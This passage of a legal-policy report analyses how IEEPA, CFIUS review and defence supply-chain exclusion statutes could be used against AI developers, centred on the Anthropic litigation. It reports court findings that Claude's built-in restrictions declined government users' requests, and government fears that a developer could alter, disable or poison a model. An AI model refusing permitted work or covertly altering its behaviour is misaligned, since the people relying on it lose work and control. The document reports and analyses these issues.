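Roberts and two other justices also made a broader argument based on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it hands over powers of great economic or political importance. The government wanted an exception for emergencies and foreign affairs. Roberts refused, partly because emergency powers tempt Presidents to find emergencies. He wrote that only "a veto-proof majority in Congress" could have restrained the President under the government's reading. The argument did not have a majority because the three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

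The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were real emergencies, and the government argued that judges cannot review emergency declarations. The Court also expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. Presidents can still use IEEPA to block property and prohibit transactions, which would matter much more to an AI developer than tariffs do.

#### Getting the money back

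By March 4, 2026, more than 330,000 importers had paid or deposited about $166 billion in IEEPA tariffs on over 53 million shipments, according to a Customs official's declaration quoted in Thompson Hine's *CIT Suspends Earlier Order Directing IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026).

The government asked for 90 days to let the "political branches" consider their options, but the Federal Circuit sent the case back to the trade court on March 2, according to Mondaq's *Two Weeks After SCOTUS Ruling, Courts Push CBP to Move Forward* (2026). Customs normally settles the duty on a shipment after about 314 days, and importers then have 180 days to protest. On March 27, Judge Richard Eaton, who handles the refund cases, extended refunds to shipments for which both periods had expired (Thompson Hine, 2026).

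Payments began around May 11 and reached about $100 billion, including interest, by July 31, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). The total was more than $115 billion as of August (Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, 2026). That left roughly $50 billion outstanding six months after the Supreme Court ruled. In October, Customs cleared nearly 16 million more imports from the backlog in just over two weeks (Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*).

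Thousands of importers, many of them small, were still waiting for refunds in November. Some had hit technical errors in the refund system or filed the wrong paperwork, while others had imported through a larger company that was the official importer. On October 8 the trade court allowed a class action on behalf of all importers who had paid the tariffs. Lawyers for the class have asked for automatic refunds, and the government has until December 9 to respond. The government wants to limit refunds to importers who sued, and has told the Federal Circuit that Supreme Court precedent bars an order covering everyone, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

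Refunds also miss many of the people who bore the cost, because they go to importers, who need not share them with customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices, according to *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* (James, 2026).

After losing in court over his IEEPA tariffs, the President imposed a temporary 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The trade court ruled that unlawful too. On December 2, 2026, businesses filed a proposed class action over the more than $31 billion that the government had collected from the tariff. But Section 122 limits such tariffs to 15% and 150 days, so the tariff expired in July without anyone having to win a final appeal. IEEPA has no comparable limit, and an order under it can continue as long as a President keeps renewing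 the emergency.

The harm from a wrongful order against an AI developer would be harder to remedy than the harm from the tariffs. The Treasury received the tariff money and can refund it with interest. If the government wrongly shuts off a model for a year, the Treasury has no payments to refund, and the APA does not allow a court to award money damages for the developer's lost sales. A developer therefore has a stronger argument than the importers had for suspending an order during an appeal. But a judge may be more reluctant to suspend an order when officials warn of cyberattacks than when they warn of trade deficits.

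### Executive Order 13873 and its procedures

Presidents can also use IEEPA slowly and with published procedures. On May 15, 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign technology in American communications networks. The order lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit transactions in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" if the transactions pose an undue risk to American infrastructure or an unacceptable risk to national security.

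The order did not explain how the Secretary should decide a case. Commerce proposed procedures for comment in November 2019, then issued an interim rule in January 2021 and a final rule in December 2024. Under the procedures, Commerce consults other departments and sends the companies a written initial decision with its reasons. The companies ordinarily have 30 days to answer or propose a way to reduce the risk. Commerce then issues a written final decision, normally within 180 days of starting the review, and publishes any prohibition.

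A company in such a case gets advance notice, reasons and a chance to respond, although Commerce can withhold classified information. The company can also ask a court to review the final decision. Commerce had therefore already written such protections into an emergency programme before it sent the June 2026 letter.

The procedures slowed Commerce down. It first used them to ban a company's products in June 2024, more than five years after Trump signed the order, when it acted against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. New sales had to stop in July and software updates in September. Commerce has also used the order to issue rules covering a whole class of products, including the connected-vehicle rule.

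Much of the five-year delay came before any case began, while Commerce was writing the procedures and a new administration was taking over. Now that the procedures are in place, a new case should move faster, but 180 days is still longer than the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

### What IEEPA could do to an AI model

A President who wanted to restrict a frontier model would first need an emergency with a foreign source. The emergency President Obama declared over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 is already available, and it was the basis for the unfinished 2024 proposal on foreign customers of cloud companies. A President could cite it against a model built in California, arguing that foreign hackers would use the model.

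The transaction must also involve property in which a foreigner has an interest. A foreign customer's subscription would probably qualify, and so might a foreign investor's stake in the developer. An American company's sale to an American user ordinarily would not. In principle, IEEPA could therefore support an order to stop serving foreigners but not an order to shut the model down in the United States. In practice, an order limited to foreigners may still cut off Americans, as Anthropic's shutdown for all users in June suggests.

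Once thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model, it is also hard to identify whose property the government would be restricting. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that some of the code behind Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, was not property under IEEPA because nobody could own or control it.

IEEPA has one clear advantage over export law for regulating a model that customers use over the internet. The government does not have to show that anything has been exported, because the statute covers dealings in property more generally. The government could therefore avoid much of the argument over whether sending a prompt and receiving an answer amounts to an export. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable points out that sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services.

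According to the essay, IEEPA is nonetheless a weaker basis than export controls for the June order, because OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter and Executive Order 13873 was aimed at imports from foreign adversaries. The executive order would fit a Chinese model running in American networks much better than an American model with foreign users.

OFAC's one fast power against a single organization is to freeze its property during an investigation. In February 2004 it froze the assets of the Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi-based Islamic charity. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that OFAC had violated the charity's right to due process, partly by failing to tell it the reasons in time, but upheld its designation as a supporter of terrorism. A freeze would stop an AI developer from paying its staff and running its servers. It would also be an extreme step against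 a large American company, and nothing suggests that officials have considered it.

#### Whether the Berman Amendment protects a model

The Berman Amendment is probably the largest obstacle to using IEEPA against an AI model. Much of the text, images and code that a chatbot produces would clearly be informational material if a person had made it. The judges in the TikTok cases refused to let the government avoid the amendment by regulating the business behind the app. By that reasoning, a ban on selling foreigners access to a model would indirectly restrict the export of its answers.

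The government could credibly reply that OFAC has long read the amendment as protecting only materials that already exist when the transaction takes place. Under this reading, a finished book is exempt but a commission to write one is not. A model's answer looks more like a commission, because the model produces it after the customer asks. The TikTok rulings point the other way, since they protected a service on which people would share videos they had not yet made. No court has decided which comparison fits AI better.

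It is even less clear whether the amendment protects model weights. A developer can send weights as a file, and the amendment covers any medium. But people want weights mainly to run a model, which makes them similar to software, and OFAC does not extend the exemption to software under export controls. The amendment also excludes information covered by the espionage laws and some materials that Congress had restricted through an older export statute. The government would therefore have a better chance of restricting a dangerous model's weights than its ordinary conversations.

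A developer could also go to court more easily under IEEPA than under ECRA. IEEPA does not exempt agencies from the APA, so the developer could ask a judge to review what Commerce or Treasury had done to carry out the President's order. The developer could read that order in the Federal Register, along with the declaration of emergency it relied on. Judges usually give officials wide latitude on foreign threats, so the developer might well lose, but it could make the government defend its evidence.

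## The record of foreign-investment review

Under IEEPA, a President can restrict a company's business on the day he signs an order. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) must meet deadlines set by Congress, and its staff deal with the companies for weeks or months before anyone decides. But if the President then blocks an investment, courts can review less of his decision than they could under IEEPA.

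The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, which also includes the Commerce, Defense, State, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments. It reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, some purchases of land near sensitive sites, and smaller investments in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Its authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which, unlike most of that Act, does not expire.

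### The statutory clock

Companies usually file voluntarily, although the law requires a filing for some investments in makers of critical technologies. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets these limits for a notice:

| Stage | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | CFIUS looks for a security risk; the Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat within the first 30 days |
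| Investigation | 45 days | CFIUS examines harder cases and negotiates conditions |
| Extension | 15 days, once | Only in "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Presidential decision | 15 days | The President blocks the deal or lets it proceed |

The stages add up to 120 days, but a case can take much longer. The deadlines stop when Congress fails to fund the government. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS wrote that funding lapses had stopped the deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total. Companies can also ask to withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the 120-day process. They often agree to this because otherwise the case would go to the President with the problem unsolved.

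If companies do not file a deal with CFIUS, it can open a review years after the deal has closed, and the President can order the buyer to sell. A cleared deal has a "safe harbor", which means officials cannot reopen the case unless, for example, the companies gave them false information or seriously broke an agreement.

### How cases end

The committee assessed 347 transactions in 2025, 140 of them through declarations and 207 through notices.

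| Outcome of the 2025 notices | Number |
|---|---|
| Went to investigation | 114 |
| Involved mitigation measures of some kind | 25 |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Abandoned over security concerns | 7 |
| Abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Presidential prohibitions | 2 |

Most deals go through without conditions. Not counting days lost to funding lapses, CFIUS cleared 67% of all transactions in the first 30 or 45 days. Cases that reached an investigation took a median of 91 days. In the ten years from 2016, companies filed 2,263 notices and Presidents issued nine decisions, about one for every 250 notices.

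Contested cases mostly end in a mitigation agreement or a withdrawal. In a mitigation agreement, the companies accept conditions in return for clearance. They may have to keep data in the United States, limit who can see certain technology, appoint a government-approved security officer, or pay for outside audits. Government agencies then monitor the companies and can recommend fines or a new review if they break the terms.

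Companies have good reasons to accept. The buyer has usually arranged its financing and agreed on a closing date with the seller, and a long dispute could end the deal even if the buyer won. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) reports that the share of notices with mitigation stayed at 12% for a second year, while more companies withdrew and abandoned their deals. The small number of presidential prohibitions therefore understates how often CFIUS stops an investment.

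### Ralls v. CFIUS

Before suspending or prohibiting a deal, the President must find "credible evidence" that the foreign investor might threaten national security, and must also find that no other law except IEEPA is adequate to deal with the threat. Under section 4565(e) of Title 50, these findings and actions "shall not be subject to judicial review". Takiguchi (2026) argues that courts should review the substance of these decisions, but points to a second barrier, that the APA does not cover the President's own actions.

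The main test of the bar came from Ralls Corporation, a small American wind-power company whose two owners were Chinese nationals who worked for Sany, a Chinese manufacturer. In March 2012, Ralls bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. FindLaw's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* contains the appeals court's account of what followed.

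Ralls notified CFIUS of the purchase on June 28, after completing it. On July 25, CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction and stay off the sites. A week later, it also barred Ralls from selling the companies until it had removed everything from the sites, including the concrete foundations. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell on September 28, 92 days after it notified CFIUS.

Ralls had answered officials' questions and given them a presentation, but it said nobody had told it their main concern. The government did not dispute that it had shown Ralls none of the evidence. As government lawyers conceded in court, other foreign-owned turbines already stood near the same airspace, so Ralls could only guess why officials treated its own differently.

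In 2013 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the statute "not the least bit ambiguous" about the role of the courts and dismissed most of the case. It later dismissed the rest. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed in July 2014. It held that the statute's bar on judicial review covers the President's decision to block a deal, but does not clearly cover a constitutional complaint about the procedure leading up to it. Courts require clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant to shut out constitutional claims, and the judges found none.

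The government also argued that Ralls had bought the wind farms, which were worth about $6 million, knowing that a President might undo the purchase. The court answered that Ralls owned them under Oregon law as soon as the sale closed, and that the government could not escape the Constitution's guarantee of due process by warning people that it might take their property.

Due process required officials to tell Ralls what they proposed to do, give it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply before the President acted. The judges took this standard from cases about foreign groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. Ralls did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the President's mind. The government could still withhold classified evidence, and the President did not have to explain his thinking on sensitive questions.

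The victory did little for Ralls itself. The district court ordered CFIUS to hand over the unclassified material, consider a written rebuttal and send the President an updated recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. The two sides settled in November 2015, more than three years after the presidential order. Welitzkin (2015) reported in *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS* that Ralls still had to sell, although it could now sell to a buyer the government had rejected.

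Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that the government had its own reason to settle, which was to avoid a ruling on whether CFIUS could issue binding orders without the President. That power made companies more willing to accept the committee's terms. In 2018 Congress expressly allowed CFIUS to suspend a pending deal during its review.

### The Suirui case

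After Ralls, CFIUS began sending companies "due process letters" that set out its concerns and the unclassified information supporting them. No court examined the practice until 2026, when the government sued Suirui, a Chinese video-communications company.

Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of display systems, in February 2020 without notifying CFIUS. Jupiter's customers included the military and operators of critical infrastructure. The committee first contacted the companies in March 2024, and they filed that October, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Sues to Enforce President Trump's Order* (2026). The companies rejected the conditions CFIUS proposed. President Trump ordered Suirui to sell in July 2025, and the government sued in February 2026 after Suirui missed an extended deadline (Justice Department, 2026).

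The companies argued that the letters had only summarized the evidence. The judge let them raise that defence over the government's objection, but decided that the letters had probably given them enough information to respond. On May 26, 2026, the court put Jupiter under an independent receiver while the case continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026).

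The judge did not simply take the government's word that waiting would cause serious harm. But Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) explains that the court accepted Suirui's control as a danger in itself, without proof that the company had misused it. Suirui appealed, but by mid-June the receiver expected Jupiter to run out of cash within a month, so even a successful appeal might come too late for the business.

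Suirui received a much better explanation than Ralls had. The case does less to show that CFIUS acts quickly, because Suirui controlled Jupiter for more than six years before the receiver took over, and CFIUS did not contact the companies during the first four.

### ByteDance and the order nobody enforced

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, bought another video app, Musical.ly, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. It did not notify CFIUS, which opened a review in 2019. On August 14, 2020, eight days after his IEEPA order against ByteDance, President Trump used section 721 to give the company 90 days to sell TikTok's American business.

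Two days before the deadline, ByteDance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to December 4, and then let it pass without going to court. In 2021 the new administration had the case put on hold while it reconsidered.

Years of negotiation followed. By August 2022 TikTok had offered a long draft agreement under which Oracle, an American technology company, would guard users' data and inspect the app's code. The agreement would have let the government shut TikTok down in the United States if the company broke certain terms. Officials never accepted it and eventually insisted on a sale. Congress passed its own law in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld, and ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture in January 2026.

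It took almost five and a half years and a new statute to produce roughly the result that the order had demanded within 90 days. No court ever ruled on whether buying Musical.ly in 2017 gave the President power over the whole of TikTok in 2020. The delay left 170 million American users exposed to any serious danger TikTok posed. It also kept ByteDance under an order that no judge had tested, when the danger may not have been serious.

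### U.S. Steel and the golden share

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for about $14.9 billion. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, as did President Biden and Donald Trump during an election year. The members of CFIUS could not agree and sent the decision to Biden in December 2024. He blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025.

Three days later the companies sued, claiming that Biden had made up his mind for political reasons before the review ended. They relied on Ralls, arguing that a fair hearing means little if the person deciding has already promised the result. The court never ruled on that argument. In April President Trump ordered CFIUS to review the deal again, and in June he allowed it on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement.

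The agreement gave the government a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, with special rights but no claim on profits. The company needs the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, cut promised investments, send production abroad or close certain plants. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois after officials reportedly warned that the President would block the move.

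Reversing Biden's order took a little over five months, much less time than Ralls needed to reach a settlement. But the correction came from a new President, who attached his own conditions. Some have an obvious link to national security, since the country may need domestic steel in a war. The link is harder to see for the condition about the company's name.

### Chips, AI and personal data

Four of the nine presidential decisions from 2016 to 2025 concerned chips or chipmaking equipment. The quickest came in March 2018, when President Trump blocked a hostile takeover of Qualcomm, an American chip designer, by Broadcom, which was then based in Singapore. CFIUS had ordered Qualcomm to postpone a shareholder vote on the takeover eight days earlier. The most recent decision, in January 2026, involved a much smaller deal. Trump ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give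 up chip assets it had bought from Emcore for about $2.9 million in 2024.

None of the nine concerned a frontier developer, but CFIUS has dealt with AI companies without a case reaching the President. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made a venture fund of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had backed. Cerebras, another AI chip company, filed to go public in September 2024 but had to wait until March 2025 for CFIUS to clear an investment by G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi.

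Personal data can be enough for CFIUS to act. In 2019 a Chinese company agreed, under pressure from CFIUS, to sell the dating app Grindr. Grindr made no weapons or advanced technology, but it held data on its users' locations and sexual orientation, which a foreign intelligence service could have used for blackmail.

### National security creep

*National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) uses cases like Grindr to argue that security review keeps spreading into ordinary business. The committee once reviewed a small number of deals, mostly with an obvious connection to defence, but now reviews hundreds a year, including minority investments and land purchases. Because it works in secret and can return to a deal after it has closed, companies cannot protect themselves simply by drafting a better contract.

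Courts usually defer to the government on national security, but the government now applies the term to much of the economy. Eichensehr and Hwang think judges may respond by deferring less in general, or by deferring only on traditional concerns such as espionage and military technology. McCusker (2025) criticizes CFIUS more directly, for lacking strong judicial review, a strict mandate from Congress and a duty to explain its decisions.

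Defenders of the process can reply that it is more disciplined than most security powers. Deadlines force officials to decide, several departments have to take part, and senior officials must certify the result to Congress. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to work on the reviews. The number of notices also fell from 286 in 2022 to 207 in 2025, which suggests that the review is no longer expanding. Kirkland & Ellis instead sees a stable number of filings but more bad outcomes for the companies.

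The reply is persuasive for routine cases and much weaker for politically important ones. Expert staff could not settle the U.S. Steel case, and two Presidents reached opposite results on the same takeover within six months. The deadlines have not prevented long disputes either, as ByteDance found. Courts have so far shown little sign of the change in deference that Eichensehr and Hwang expected. The Suirui judge deferred heavily, but Jupiter supplied the military, so even a judge who distrusted economic claims might have done the same. That makes the case a weaker test of their prediction than U.S. Steel would have been.

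### The British comparison

Britain's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022, and the government blocked its first deal under the Act that July (Eichensehr and Hwang, *National Security Creep in Cross-Border Investments*, 2022). Buyers must notify the government of many acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A minister makes the final decision, but the Act, unlike the American law, does not bar courts from reviewing it. A company normally has 28 days to ask a judge to decide whether the order was lawful, fair and proportionate.

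LetterOne, an investment company whose founders included Russian businessmen under British sanctions, went to court after a minister ordered it in December 2022 to sell Upp, a small broadband provider in eastern England. The High Court dismissed its claim in November 2024. The court examined whether the forced sale was proportionate to the risk, a question that American judges cannot ask about a presidential order, but it gave great weight to the minister's judgement. English courts can also hold closed hearings in which security-cleared lawyers challenge secret evidence on a company's behalf.

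LetterOne had already sold Upp by the time it lost in court. The case suggests that open access to the courts does not stop a government from acting on security grounds, and that a company can wait almost two years for a ruling.

### What transfers to AI models

The committee can act only when a foreign investor is involved, so it has no power over a model release as such. But several frontier developers have taken money from Gulf state funds, and as a condition of clearing an investment like that, the committee could restrict who may see a model's weights or where the developer keeps them. It could not use section 721 to make an American company with only American owners withdraw a model.

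Export controls can expand CFIUS's role. Title 50 counts emerging technologies under section 4817 of ECRA as "critical technologies", and Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic cited that section. If the letter had validly placed the two models under it, some of the company's foreign investors might have had to file with CFIUS.

The due process letter is the easiest part of CFIUS practice to copy. Officials worried about a jailbreak could write down what the technique does, leave out the classified details, and give the developer a day or two to respond. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence before the June order. Since the Ralls ruling rests on the Constitution, ECRA's exemption from the APA does not by itself defeat a similar due process claim. The developer would still have to show that it had lost property, such as existing contracts with customers. In an emergency, courts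 also sometimes allow the government to act first and hear objections afterwards.

The committee's temporary orders also suggest a useful limit. CFIUS froze the Ralls project 27 days after the company filed, and the freeze lasted 65 days. CFIUS could not extend it indefinitely because the law gave the President a deadline to decide. The June export letter had no end date, and Commerce did not have to take the question to anyone else.

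The full timetable would suit AI badly. Even without an extension, it takes 105 days, more than two-thirds of the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. A company waiting for a buyer can usually keep operating, while a developer earns nothing from a model it has had to withdraw. A forced sale, the usual remedy, would not work either. Selling Jupiter to an American owner would remove the risk that officials identified, but a model that can help with cyberattacks would be just as capable under a new owner.

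A safe harbor would also be harder to offer for AI models. The buyer and the assets that CFIUS reviews may stay the same for years, but users can find a new jailbreak the week after officials clear a model, so a promise never to reopen the case would be reckless. Officials could instead promise to reopen it only for new evidence, which would give developers more protection than Lutnick's letter of June 30 gave Anthropic.

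## Supply chain exclusion and compelled production

As a customer, the government does not need a foreign link to act against an American company. It can stop buying from the company, and two statutes also let it keep the company's products out of other contractors' work for the government.

The Defense Department used both statutes against Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. A week earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened to do nearly the opposite and force Anthropic to supply the models under the Defense Production Act.

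### The two exclusion statutes

In 2010, Congress enacted what is now section 3252 of Title 10 because it was concerned that a global technology industry had exposed military systems to attack. In 2018, it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which includes section 4713 of Title 41. Officials had hardly used these powers before 2026. Lawfare, a legal website, found one public case, a 2025 order under the 2018 Act against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Lawfare found no American company that officials had designated.

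| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Defense | Head of the agency |
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | Information technology more generally |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct feared | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
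| Notice to the company | None required before the decision | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations further require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

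Section 3252 lets the Secretary withhold the basis for an exclusion. If he does, the statute also bars federal courts from reviewing the exclusion, although a constitutional claim might survive, as it did in the Ralls case on foreign investment. But in Anthropic's case, the department filed the whole administrative record on the court's public docket.

A company facing exclusion under section 4713 normally receives a notice and has 30 days to respond. The notice must explain the basis for the exclusion, but only as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow. In urgent cases, officials can exclude the company first and hear from it "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

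### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in Anthropic's challenge under section 3252. The lawsuits use the name Department of War, which the administration adopted in September 2025.

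In fall 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

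On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On its face, this ban covered business unrelated to defence.

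The paperwork came the following week. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. In a four-page memo dated March 2, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

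### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on March 26. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, so her order remained in effect. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed.

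#### Retaliation

To win its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. Lin found that officials' writing showed the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo, had treated the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it.

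The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action because of the contract terms alone. Its lawyers weakened that argument by claiming that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed, which implied that accepting the terms would not have prevented that action. Lin also noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

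#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment usually requires a hearing before the government gives a company a damaging label and takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to be considered for federal contracts. Lin accepted that officials can act first in a real emergency, but found that the department had not shown one. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

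A hearing could have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with a model in mid-operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot view, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The department also tests each new model before using it. During the lawsuit, the government stopped relying on Michael's warning about such interference and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

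#### Definition, procedure and reasons

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. It argued that the ban therefore had no legal effect, but Lin held that contractors had every reason to take a Secretary's order literally.

On the designation, Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks by adversaries. Under that reading, the law did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms, even if that insistence made officials doubt its trustworthiness.

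Lin also noted that the department conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measures were available, but the record did not show that anyone had considered any, and his letters to Congress did not discuss them. Michael had written the risk assessment, which the regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write. Lin did not think the errors were harmless, because a fuller assessment might have changed Hegseth's mind.

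Finally, she found the designation arbitrary and capricious, mainly because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael had produced the assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly announced its conclusion, and the government's explanation of the danger kept changing. Michael's friendly email of March 4 also supported this finding.

#### What the government won

Lin rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim against the President's order because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Anthropic also claimed that individual agencies had issued unlawful orders to drop its products. It won that claim against the Defense Department and eight other agencies, including the Treasury. It lost against five more, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record showed that they had taken only interim steps.

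Lin cancelled the designation and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the orders. She left the department free to drop Claude through ordinary procurement. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

### Trust and the choice of supplier

The government had a better case than these defeats suggest. No company has a right to sell to the armed forces, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government can choose its suppliers and set its terms of purchase. Officials can reasonably refuse to depend on a company that wants a say in how soldiers use its product. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions.

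Trust is also a legitimate concern with a product that buyers cannot fully inspect. The government worried about undisclosed guardrails that reflected the company's "private view of morality", as Lawfare put it. Anthropic trains values into Claude, and a model might not fully assist in an unusual situation that testers had not tried. A commander should not need proof of sabotage before choosing another supplier. Declining to buy Claude also would not keep it out of a subcontractor's product.

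Lin accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier. But the department had used a power with much wider consequences than a lost sale, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic in particular, which officials had tied to the company's statements in the press.

The government also weakened its security argument by narrowing the designation in court. Justice Department lawyers said that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Permitting that use is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would poison its models.

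### The D.C. Circuit petition

Under Section 4713, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It did agree to hear the case quickly.

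At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The other two judges ruled for the department on September 25, which was 200 days after Anthropic filed.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority led by Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, found ample support for the exclusion. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as intended.

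The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority relied on ordinary definitions, under which "manipulate" can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" can mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, the issue is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotations appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case.

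Henderson replied in dissent that the statute is about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the department considered unreasonable.

The statutory text partly supports both readings. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in its list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples before it, and Henderson's reading fits those examples better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, so the majority's definition could cover all of these developers. Their remaining protection would be the requirement that an exclusion be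 necessary.

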